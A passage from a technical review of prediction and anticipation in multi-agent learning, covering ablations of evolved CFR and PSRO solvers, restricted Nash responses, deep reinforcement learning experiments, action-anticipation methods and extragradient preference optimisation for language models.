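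The order of the updates can matter as much as the weight, because when players take turns, the second has more recent information. In a matrix game from Nguyen and colleagues, half-weight players who take turns settle on one equilibrium, while those who move simultaneously from the same start stay a fixed distance away from any equilibrium.

### Removing prediction from an evolved solver

The comparisons so far change one part of a method that people designed. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) instead used AlphaEvolve to search for new variants of CFR. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test keeps the versions that score best. The model could change how CFR accumulates regrets, how it turns them into a strategy and how it averages strategies. The test measured exploitability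 after 1,000 rounds on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and five-sided Liar's Dice.

The winning program, VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR), had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in Li and colleagues' comparison with the best human-designed solvers. It combines many mechanisms, so they removed them one at a time and measured the loss in performance on the four training games and on 14 games not used in the search. The scores below are differences in the base-10 logarithm of exploitability, so −1 means that exploitability became ten times higher. Each score averages the middle half of the games and ignores the extremes.

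| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Held-out games | Exploitability on held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm start | −5.256 | −2.003 | 101 times higher |
| Even discounting | −4.192 | −1.065 | 12 times higher |
| No prediction | −7.029 | −0.905 | 8 times higher |
| No extra weight on positive regrets | −0.954 | −0.204 | 1.6 times higher |
| No tracking of volatility | −0.842 | −0.029 | 7% higher |

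The warm start leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy. Uneven discounting shrinks negative totals by half or more each round and leaves positive totals almost unchanged, which serves much the same purpose as the reset in regret matching+. On the held-out games, both mattered more than prediction. On the training games, prediction mattered most by far, but the training score is fragile because it depends on only the middle two of four games. A loss of 7 means the full solver's exploitability on those two games was about ten million times lower.

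The eightfold loss in the run without prediction is the combined effect of two changes, because that run also dropped an exponent. VAD-CFR normally raises the forecast totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities, so totals of 4 and 1 become shares of 89% and 11% instead of 80% and 20%. The study has no run that removes only the forecast.

The search also produced a rule that reduces the forecast's weight over time. In round t, the weight is at most 1/(1 + t/100), and VAD-CFR lowers it further when regrets are volatile. This maximum starts at 1 and falls to one half by round 100, about one sixth by round 500, when strategy averaging begins, and about one eleventh by the end. Prediction may therefore help mainly in the early rounds, by bringing the totals close to their final proportions before averaging starts. Li and colleagues did not test the two periods separately.

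Li and colleagues' simplified solver, WOP-CFR (warm-started optimistic predictive CFR), keeps only the warm start, the uneven discounting, and the fading forecast with its exponent. Its exploitability was about 24% lower than VAD-CFR's on the held-out games (+0.119) but about six times as high on the training games (−0.802). The parts they dropped had mostly fitted VAD-CFR to the four games used in the search.

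### The same test on a population

Li and colleagues also evolved the rule PSRO uses to mix stored policies into an opponent for training each new policy. The result, SHOR-PSRO (smoothed hybrid optimistic regret PSRO), runs regret matching on the payoff table with a forecast of the next payoffs, then blends the outcome with a distribution that favours the best single policy.

Almost all of the benefit of the optimistic regret-matching loop came from regret matching itself rather than prediction. Without the loop, exploitability on the held-out games was about 19 times higher (−1.268). In a run in the paper's appendix that switched off only the forecast, the loss was 0.016 on the held-out games, or about 4% higher exploitability, and 0.018 on the training games.

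PM-PSRO (projection matching PSRO), the simplified solver, makes no forecast, yet its exploitability on the held-out games was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's (+0.059). It applies regret matching to each policy's advantage over the average policy in the population, whereas ordinary regret matching compares each policy with the current mixture. On thousands of random games with three to five players, both solvers beat ordinary regret matching, so how the loop measures payoffs seems to matter more than whether it predicts them.

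Prediction probably contributes so little here because it helps the solver reach the answer in fewer rounds, and the solver already has plenty. The payoff table has at most about 100 policies per player, its entries are exact, and the solver runs 1,000 to 3,000 rounds on it before each new policy. In the CFR experiments, by contrast, 1,000 rounds had to suffice for a whole game. The ablation tests only the forecast inside the solver, not how much PSRO gains from predicting the policy that the opponent will add next.

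The study has several other limits:

- Li and colleagues report a single evolutionary run, so another run might have favoured other mechanisms.
- Their best responses are exact. Responses from reinforcement learning are noisy, and a forecast based on the last round would carry that noise forward.
- The games have fewer than 350,000 information sets, because the researchers had to compute exploitability exactly.
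- Eleven of the 14 held-out games belong to the same families as the training games (poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice). Only Colonel Blotto and two Battleship games are of a new kind.

### When the prediction is a model of one opponent

In self-play, a wrong forecast mainly slows learning, because the player adds the real regrets after every round. Playing a best response to a model of one particular opponent is riskier. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that such a response can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong. The opponent may also notice and change its play.

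A simple hedge against an inaccurate prediction is to blend the best response with an equilibrium strategy. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) does this at every decision point, which takes about twice as much computation as the best response alone. Gains and risks rise in fixed proportion as the best response gets more weight.

The restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues developed for poker, offers a better trade-off between exploiting the opponent and being exploitable. The player prepares for an imaginary opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes p as the player's confidence in the model. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the result is the best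 response to the model among strategies whose exploitability is below some limit.

Take the earlier Rock Paper Scissors opponent who plays Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. The restricted Nash response depends on p as follows:

- Below p = 2/3, the player ignores the model and mixes evenly.
- Between p = 2/3 and p = 8/9, it plays Rock a third of the time and Paper two thirds.
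- Above p = 8/9, it always plays Paper.

The table compares these strategies with a blend that plays the best response a third of the time and the even mixture otherwise. In the third column, the opponent has moved a tenth of its play from Rock to Scissors since the player built the model.

| Strategy | Model is right | Opponent has shifted slightly | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
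| Blend | 0.083 | 0.017 | −0.333 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.167 | 0.067 | −0.333 |
| Best response (always Paper) | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1 |

The restricted Nash response earns two thirds of the best response's gain with a third of its exploitability, and earns twice as much as a blend with the same worst case. It drops Scissors, the move that does worst against the model, and keeps enough Rock to guard against an opponent who answers Paper with Scissors. After the small shift, it earns more than the best response to the outdated model. For a player who expects the worst if the model is wrong, playing the full best response makes sense only when they are almost 90% sure of the model.

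Poker shows a similar curve. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a restricted response to a player who calls far too often achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability, given an exact model of the player. Against an opponent who deviated only mildly from equilibrium, low-risk responses gained almost nothing. The full best response to that opponent was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, because a best response commits fully even when the opponent's mistake is tiny.

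A real player has to build the model while it plays. The paper tests a method that sets p according to the evidence so far and never allows exploitability above 0.15. Each method played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, with ten repetitions.

| Method | Average gain at the end | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Best response with a perfect model | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
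| Fixed blend | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with scheduled confidence | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.15 |

The scheduled method gained 8% less than the fixed blend and cut the worst exposure by more than 90%. It still earned less than a fifth of what it would have earned with a perfect model of the opponents. Because its exploitability was limited and it had only a few hundred hands of evidence, it did not exploit most of the opponents' mistakes.

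Prediction is easier if the player knows the few policies its opponent might use, as in PSRO. *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2021) learns the value of each action against each policy separately, then averages these values, weighted by the probability that the player faces each policy. For a single decision, this average gives an exact best response to the mixture. In longer games it is an approximation, because it ignores what the player will learn about its opponent later. Adding a classifier that updates the probabilities during play led to better results than training directly against the mixture, though with more variation between runs.

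### Safe adaptation with neural networks

Computing a restricted Nash response requires a search over the whole game, which isn't possible for a simulated robot with continuous movements. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) approximates this response by training against an imagined opponent with a neural-network policy. In its experiments, two agents control different joints of one simulated body, a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". One agent earns reward for moving the body forward and the other for moving it backward.

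The imagined opponent is trained to imitate ten recorded episodes of the real opponent, to stay close to a group of five policies from earlier training, and to beat the agent as the agent changes. The group of policies stands in for equilibrium play, which would be too hard to compute. Like the worst-case opponent in a restricted Nash response, the group keeps the agent prepared for play that the recordings don't contain.

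Shen and How measured adaptation, which is how well the agent does against the recorded opponent, and robustness, which is how well it does against a second opponent that keeps training to exploit it. Training directly against the recorded opponent scores 1 on adaptation and 0 on robustness, and training only against the group scores the reverse.

| Training opponent | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
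|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the group of policies | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without imitation | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without learning to beat the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Without the group of policies, the agent adapted a little better but was more exploitable than if it had trained directly against the recorded opponent. An imagined opponent that kept learning made the ant agent much more robust but made no real difference for the swimmer. In effect, the imagined opponent's learning predicts how a rival will respond to the agent's next policy, and Shen and How suggest that this exposes the agent's weaknesses during training.

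The results probably overstate how well the method works, because Shen and How chose the strength of each pressure based on rewards against the same two opponents they used for the final evaluation. An agent facing an unknown rival could not tune its caution this way, since it would only learn how exploitable it was by losing.

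## Does anticipation still help when best responses are learned by deep reinforcement learning?

In a small game, a player can compute its best response and its exploitability exactly. A neural network that controls a fighter in a video game has to learn its best response by playing until the computing budget runs out, so the response is only approximate, and its errors carry over to any forecast built on it. Each extra response also takes training time, sometimes hours. The opponent's parameters may be hidden, and even if they aren't, there may be a million of them to predict. Exploitability can only be estimated too, because nobody can compute the perfect counter to a large network. Researchers instead train an opponent to attack the network and measure how much that opponent wins.

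### Eleven policies in one network

Cloud and colleagues tested anticipatory fictitious play under these conditions. The simplest version trains one policy after another, each against random draws from a store of earlier policies. It differs from ordinary fictitious play only in deleting every second policy once the next one has trained against it. For their experiments they used neural population learning instead, which holds all the policies in one network and trains them at the same time:

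1. Pick one of the 11 policies at random as the learner.
2. Draw its opponent from the lower-numbered policies.
3. Play a full game and add it to a batch of data.
4. When the batch is full, update the whole network by reinforcement learning.

The two methods differ only in how they draw the opponent. All the opponents listed in a cell of this table are equally likely.

| Learner | Opponents, ordinary | Opponents, anticipatory |
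|---|---|---|
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Policy 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Policy 5 | 1 to 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Policy 6 | 1 to 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Policy 11 | 1 to 10 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |

Under anticipation, the odd-numbered policies make up the average and the even-numbered ones are forecasts. Policy 10, for example, learns to beat the mixture of policies 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Policy 11 then trains against that mixture with policy 10 added. The forecast makes up half of the mixture that policy 3 trains against, and a sixth of the mixture for policy 11. The actual runs began with two ordinary steps, which shifts the pattern slightly.

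The network receives the list of opponent probabilities as an extra input, which determines which of the 11 policies it plays. The part that chooses actions doesn't receive the identity of the opponent in each game, because it would then learn a separate response to each opponent instead of one response to the mixture. The part that estimates future reward does receive the opponent's number, which may make its estimates less noisy.

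Each run took about five days, or roughly 11 hours of training per policy. Cloud and colleagues ran each method ten times in each of two games:

- **TinyFighter** is a stripped-down arcade fighting game. Each player can move left, move right, kick or do nothing, and tries to reduce the other's health from 100 to zero. Players see what the opponent is doing only after a delay of four frames, about a quarter of a second. A predictable fighter is easy to exploit, so good play has to be random.
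- **Running With Scissors** is Rock Paper Scissors on a grid. Two agents walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors items, and the game ends when one tags the other. The payoff depends on what each has collected. An agent sees only a small area in front of it, so it has to guess what the opponent is carrying.

### What the test found

Cloud and colleagues estimated exploitability from within the population by measuring how much each policy earned against earlier ones. In TinyFighter, the estimated worst-case payoff was −7.4 for the anticipatory method and −10.6 for the ordinary one. (The paper omits the minus sign from the second number, but the 16% improvement it reports, as a share of the maximum reward of 20, fits only −10.6.) Anticipation cut the estimated exploitability by about 30%, but both populations were still far from equilibrium, where it would be 0.

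In Running With Scissors the two methods were essentially identical. Cloud and colleagues also played the two populations against each other. In Running With Scissors, where an agent can earn at most about 60 points, the ordinary agents won by an average of 4.60 points, with a 90% margin of error of 3.50. In TinyFighter the difference was 0.73 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Cloud and colleagues think the result may be mixed because 11 policies are too few, since anticipation reliably helped in their random matrix games only after about 130 best responses. They doubt that one network could hold more than 100 policies, since the original work on neural population learning used eight. Policies could instead be trained one after another, but at 11 hours each, 130 would take about two months.

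Population size probably does not fully explain why anticipation lost its advantage in Running With Scissors. In plain Rock Paper Scissors, which has the same payoffs, 11 best responses are enough for anticipation to help under the tie-breaking order used earlier. The ordinary average then has an exploitability of 2/11, while the anticipatory average contains each move twice and has an exploitability of 0. In Running With Scissors, the learned responses may have been too rough for a small correction to matter, or searching and scouting may add so many strategies that the game no longer behaves like Rock Paper Scissors.

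The exploitability measure also weakens the TinyFighter result. What one policy earns against a population is only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could earn. A population that had learned nothing would look almost unexploitable, because its members couldn't exploit anyone. To rule this out, Cloud and colleagues played the populations against each other, and it is reassuring that the two were similarly strong in TinyFighter. But agents that are equally strong overall may still differ in how well they exploit a particular mixture. The paper's formula also averages over every earlier policy, including the forecasts that the anticipatory method leaves out of its average. Training a fresh attacker against each finished average would have been a cleaner test, though it would have required even more training.

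### Predicting actions instead of parameters

Lookahead and LOLA predict a single learning step instead of an entire best response, but the prediction can still be large because they predict the step as a change in the opponent's parameters. Cloud and colleagues' network for Running With Scissors has about 1.3 million parameters, while the part that chooses actions has 30 outputs. Games with more possible situations usually need larger networks, and so larger predictions. An agent that can't see the opponent's parameters also has to infer them from behaviour.

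Estimating the gradients is also difficult. DiCE, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses sampled games to estimate how a change in an agent's policy would alter the opponent's learning step. The agent has to play a new set of games for every simulated step, which takes time, and the estimates are noisy.

Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed predicting how the opponent's action will change instead. Their method builds on MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each agent has an actor that chooses actions from the agent's own observations and a critic that estimates the agent's return from everyone's actions. The critics are needed only in training. An agent predicts as follows:

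1. It takes a situation from stored past games and computes the action each agent would now choose there.
2. It uses the opponent's critic to find the direction in which the opponent's action would have to move to earn more.
3. It shifts the opponent's action in that direction by an amount proportional to a prediction length η: Δa₂ = η · ∂Q₂/∂a₂, where Q₂ is the opponent's estimated return.
4. It improves its own policy against the shifted action.

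Bighashdel and colleagues built both a lookahead version and a shaping version.

Their first test game shows the effect. Two agents each choose the probability of playing their first action, and the equilibrium is for both to choose 0.5. Suppose agent 1 is at 0.7 and agent 2 is at 0.5. Agent 1's gradient is then zero, so a plain learner stays at 0.7 while agent 2 starts to move up. With η = 0.8, the value used in the experiment, agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move to 0.82. Its gradient against that prediction is −0.64, so it immediately moves back towards 0.5.

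Bighashdel and colleagues argue that for small η the shifted action is exactly what a parameter step of some other length would produce, so shifting the action directly loses little. Their argument treats the opponent's action as a single number. If an action has several components, such as the forces on several joints, a parameter step may also change its direction, so the two kinds of prediction agree only roughly.

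A direct comparison of the two approaches gave DiCE agents access to each other's exact parameters, so they didn't have to infer them. The Exit Room is a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, which agents see as images. The agents do best together when both walk to the doors on the right, but each is tempted by the doors on the left. The smallest version of the game has 225 states and the largest has about 11 million. Rewards in the game range from 0 to 1.

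| Game | Measure | Predicting parameters (DiCE) | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action game above | Distance from equilibrium | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Two-action game above | Extra training time | 106% | 13% |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Average reward | −2.16 | −2.08 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Extra training time | 118% | 16% |
| Exit Room, smallest | Normalised reward | 0.91 | 1.00 |
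| Exit Room, largest | Normalised reward | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Exit Room | Extra training time | 139% | 24% |

In the small games, predicting actions mainly saved time compared with DiCE. In the largest Exit Room it also gave much better results, because the noise in DiCE's gradient estimates grew with the number of states. The difference in time was larger for agents that reasoned further ahead. For fourth-order agents, which assume that their opponents are third-order predictors, the extra time was 541% with DiCE and 94% with action prediction.

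Three versions of MADDPG without a predicted learning step failed to reach equilibrium in the two-action game and failed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, PR2 (probabilistic recursive reasoning), models how the other agents will respond, but not how they will learn.

The prediction length still needed tuning because the usable range was narrow. In the largest Exit Room, a length of 0.1 had the same effect as no prediction, and a length of 1.3 made learning unstable. Bighashdel and colleagues used 1, the best setting.

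### Deep agents with a common goal

Bighashdel and colleagues also applied hierarchical learning anticipation, the leader-and-follower scheme for partners described earlier, to action prediction. They ordered the agents from most to least influential, judged by how strongly each one's action would influence the others' next steps, instead of drawing the order at random.

In one test, two agents that can't see each other move around a plane, and each approaches one of three landmarks, two green and one grey. They earn 2 if both reach the same green landmark, 0.4 if both reach the grey one, and −20 if they go to different green ones. Any other combination earns nothing. Against a partner who chooses at random, a green landmark earns −6 on average and the grey one earns 0.13. MADDPG agents sometimes found a green landmark together, but the penalty usually led them to choose the grey one. Only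 the agents that predicted in order reached the best outcome in every run.

The next table covers six standard tasks. Three use simple moving particles, and three use simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. A score of 0 means the team did no better than agents trained independently, and 1 means it did as well as a single central controller.

| Task | MADDPG | PR2 | Ordered prediction, random order | Ordered prediction, ranked by influence |
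|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Physical Deception | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predator-Prey | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Ordered prediction did better in every task and kept most of its gain when the order was random. PR2 beat MADDPG in only one task, by a hundredth, and did clearly worse in Predator-Prey. So modelling how a partner will respond was not enough to help in these tasks.

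It is less clear that the prediction itself produced the gain. Ordered agents also update one after another, so each follower responds to its leader's new action, while MADDPG agents all move at once. A run with the same order but no prediction would have separated the two effects, and a run in which all agents predict simultaneously would have shown whether the miscoordination seen in small games also appears in deep learning. The best prediction lengths in these tasks were between 0.003 and 0.04. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the Exit Room's because the scale of the critics differs between games, but a designer clearly can't use the same setting for every task.

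### Looking several steps ahead

A designer who trains all the agents can access all their parameters and simulate several of their learning steps. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this to fix a problem with adversarial training, in which one agent learns to find another's weaknesses so that the other can repair them. Adversarial training works in zero-sum games, but in a cooperative game the attacker can refuse to cooperate, which teaches its partner nothing.

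Rational policy gradient requires every attacker to play a best response to some possible partner, so sabotage for its own sake is ruled out. Each attacker trains only to earn its own reward, but it does so with a special training partner called a manipulator. The manipulator tries to steer the attacker towards a policy that exposes the victim. One update works like this:

1. Copies of the agents take N simulated learning steps with their manipulators.
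2. The updated copies play each other, which shows how well the adversarial goal is being met.
3. Each manipulator changes its policy to improve that result, with a gradient that runs back through all N simulated steps.
4. The real agents take one ordinary learning step with the manipulators.

In Rock Paper Scissors, attacker and victim again cycled between moves when the number of simulated steps, N, was too small, and they settled on the even mixture only when N was above about 8. Lauffer and colleagues saw the same effect in a cooperative matrix game, where the victim has two good actions and does best against an attacker by mixing them evenly. A manipulator that looks only one step ahead keeps switching to exploit the victim's latest weakness. If it looks further, it also predicts the victim's reply, which makes the attack less attractive. This is the same damping as in the earlier gradient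 games, but with a longer forecast.

Lauffer and colleagues report the effect of longer lookahead only for matrix games. Their deep-learning experiments test their method, rational policy gradient, as a whole. In the cooking game Overcooked, they compared ways of training pairs of agents to be as different from each other as possible. With an earlier method, each agent scored 240 with its own partner but 1.25 with an agent from another pair, because agents blocked the plate dispenser when playing with an unfamiliar partner. With rational policy gradient, they scored 240 in both cases. The method also found an attacker that cut a self-trained agent's score from 240 to 4.6 just by walking round the kitchen in the opposite direction.

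Longer forecasts take more time. Adding manipulators made training about three times slower, and the gradients through the simulated steps were noisy enough to require large batches of games. The researchers found that making each simulated step larger than the real one could substitute for extra steps with less computation. The simulated learning rate was ten times the real rate in their matrix games and four times in one grid game, but the two were equal in Overcooked. The method has no convergence guarantee.

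### Trial steps for large networks

Extragradient's trial step needs no second derivatives, which suits neural networks, where even first derivatives take a lot of computation. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies extragradient and the lookahead optimiser, both described earlier, to MADDPG.

*Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L_0, L_1)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities* (Greenberg and Loizou, 2026) extends the theory for extragradient, and for a version that saves computation by reusing old gradients, to games where the gradients change faster when they are large, as researchers have observed in neural-network training. The step size has to shrink as the gradient grows. The version that reuses gradients needs stricter limits on its step size, as in the simpler games of the earlier section, and both methods reach an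 error of order 1/K after K steps. These guarantees are for the average of the iterates in monotone games. Games between deep networks are usually not monotone, and averaging every past version of a large network is impractical.

The clearest measurement of what a trial step adds comes from language models. Developers often train a model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The usual method gives each response a single score, but a group's preferences can form a cycle, as in Rock Paper Scissors, which no set of scores can fit. An alternative treats the comparison as a zero-sum game in which two players each produce a response and the preferred response wins. At equilibrium, a model wins at least half its comparisons against any other model.

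Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply extragradient to this game. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides, and its forecast of the opponent is a forecast of itself. If θ holds the model's score for each response, the update is

θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ·θ_ref + η·W(θ),

θ_new = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ·θ_ref + η·W(θ′).

W(θ) gives each response's chance of beating one drawn from the current model. The step size is η, θ_ref is a reference model, and β controls how strongly the update pulls the model back towards the reference. The first line is the trial step, and the second repeats the update from the same starting point against the model the trial step produced.

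Stopping after the first line gives online mirror descent, a standard method that makes no prediction, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with each method for ten epochs, using a second Gemma model in place of human judges. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference model.

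| Opponent | EGPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 77% |
| Online mirror descent (no trial step) | 56–58% |
| Nash-MD, which blends the opponent with the reference model | 53–56% |
| MPO (magnetic preference optimisation) | 51–53% |

Online mirror descent won about 72% of its comparisons with the reference model, so the trial step added roughly five percentage points. The gain is real but moderate, and most of it disappears against the strongest alternative. EGPO also uses two training iterations for each policy update, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. The same model supplied the training signal and judged the final responses, so the results show that EGPO plays this particular game better, but human readers might rank the models differently.

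Their simulations with ten possible responses help to explain the size of the gain. The trial step helped most when β was small. With a larger β, online mirror descent did almost as well, because the pull towards the reference model already damps the cycling. Zhou and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges quickly, but only for step sizes below about 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that this limit is too small to guide the choice of step size.

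Other kinds of damping can bring similar gains. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a pull towards a second target model, and the resulting Gemma model won 53% of its comparisons with online DPO and 56% with online IPO, two common training methods. The two studies used different models and judges, so their percentages don't show which approach is better.

### Language models that model their opponents

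Work in 2026 on language models that play games against themselves mostly predicts the opponent's next move or summarises its past, rather than predicting its policy after its next update. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a model that forms a belief about its opponent's type, chooses an action, and then predicts the opponent's most likely reply. This is opponent modelling within a game, so it doesn't account for what the opponent will learn.

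*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) comes closer to the matrix-game methods. Its policies are written texts. In each round, the model reads a summary of the opponent's past policies and writes a new policy meant to beat their average, as in ordinary fictitious play. In an anticipatory version, the model would first write the opponent's best response to the model's own average policy and add it to the summary. This extra step would add little computation, because writing a text takes far less than a reinforcement-learning run.

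Training against older opponents can slow learning when the training budget is short. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in this card game, agents trained against their own current policy did slightly better than agents trained against saved earlier versions, and better than agents trained against one fixed program. The saved versions offered more variety but weaker pressure to improve. The paper suggests that longer training might reverse the result, since variety should make an agent more robust. This is only loosely similar to the early lead of ordinary over anticipatory fictitious play, but in both cases the better opponent to train against may depend on how long training can continue.

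*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports the result closest to a null. Its language models play a 50-round game in which a seeker tries to guess where a hider will go. One model trained for 300 updates against a frozen copy of its starting version. It then beat a simple opponent, which repeats a move after winning and changes it after losing, by about 27 points in either role. It lost by 1.5 points as seeker and 0.3 as hider to an opponent that models how others model it, and by 10 to 12 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its results rose and fell between checkpoints, with no steady improvement.

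Refreshing the opponent didn't solve this. In a further experiment, the model trained in three rounds, each time against a frozen copy of its latest version. Its best checkpoint averaged 0.75 points against the opponent that models others, though the researchers caution that they searched for the best checkpoint. The model mostly became better at beating itself, as the seeker's lead over the model's own hider grew from 6.8 points to 17.
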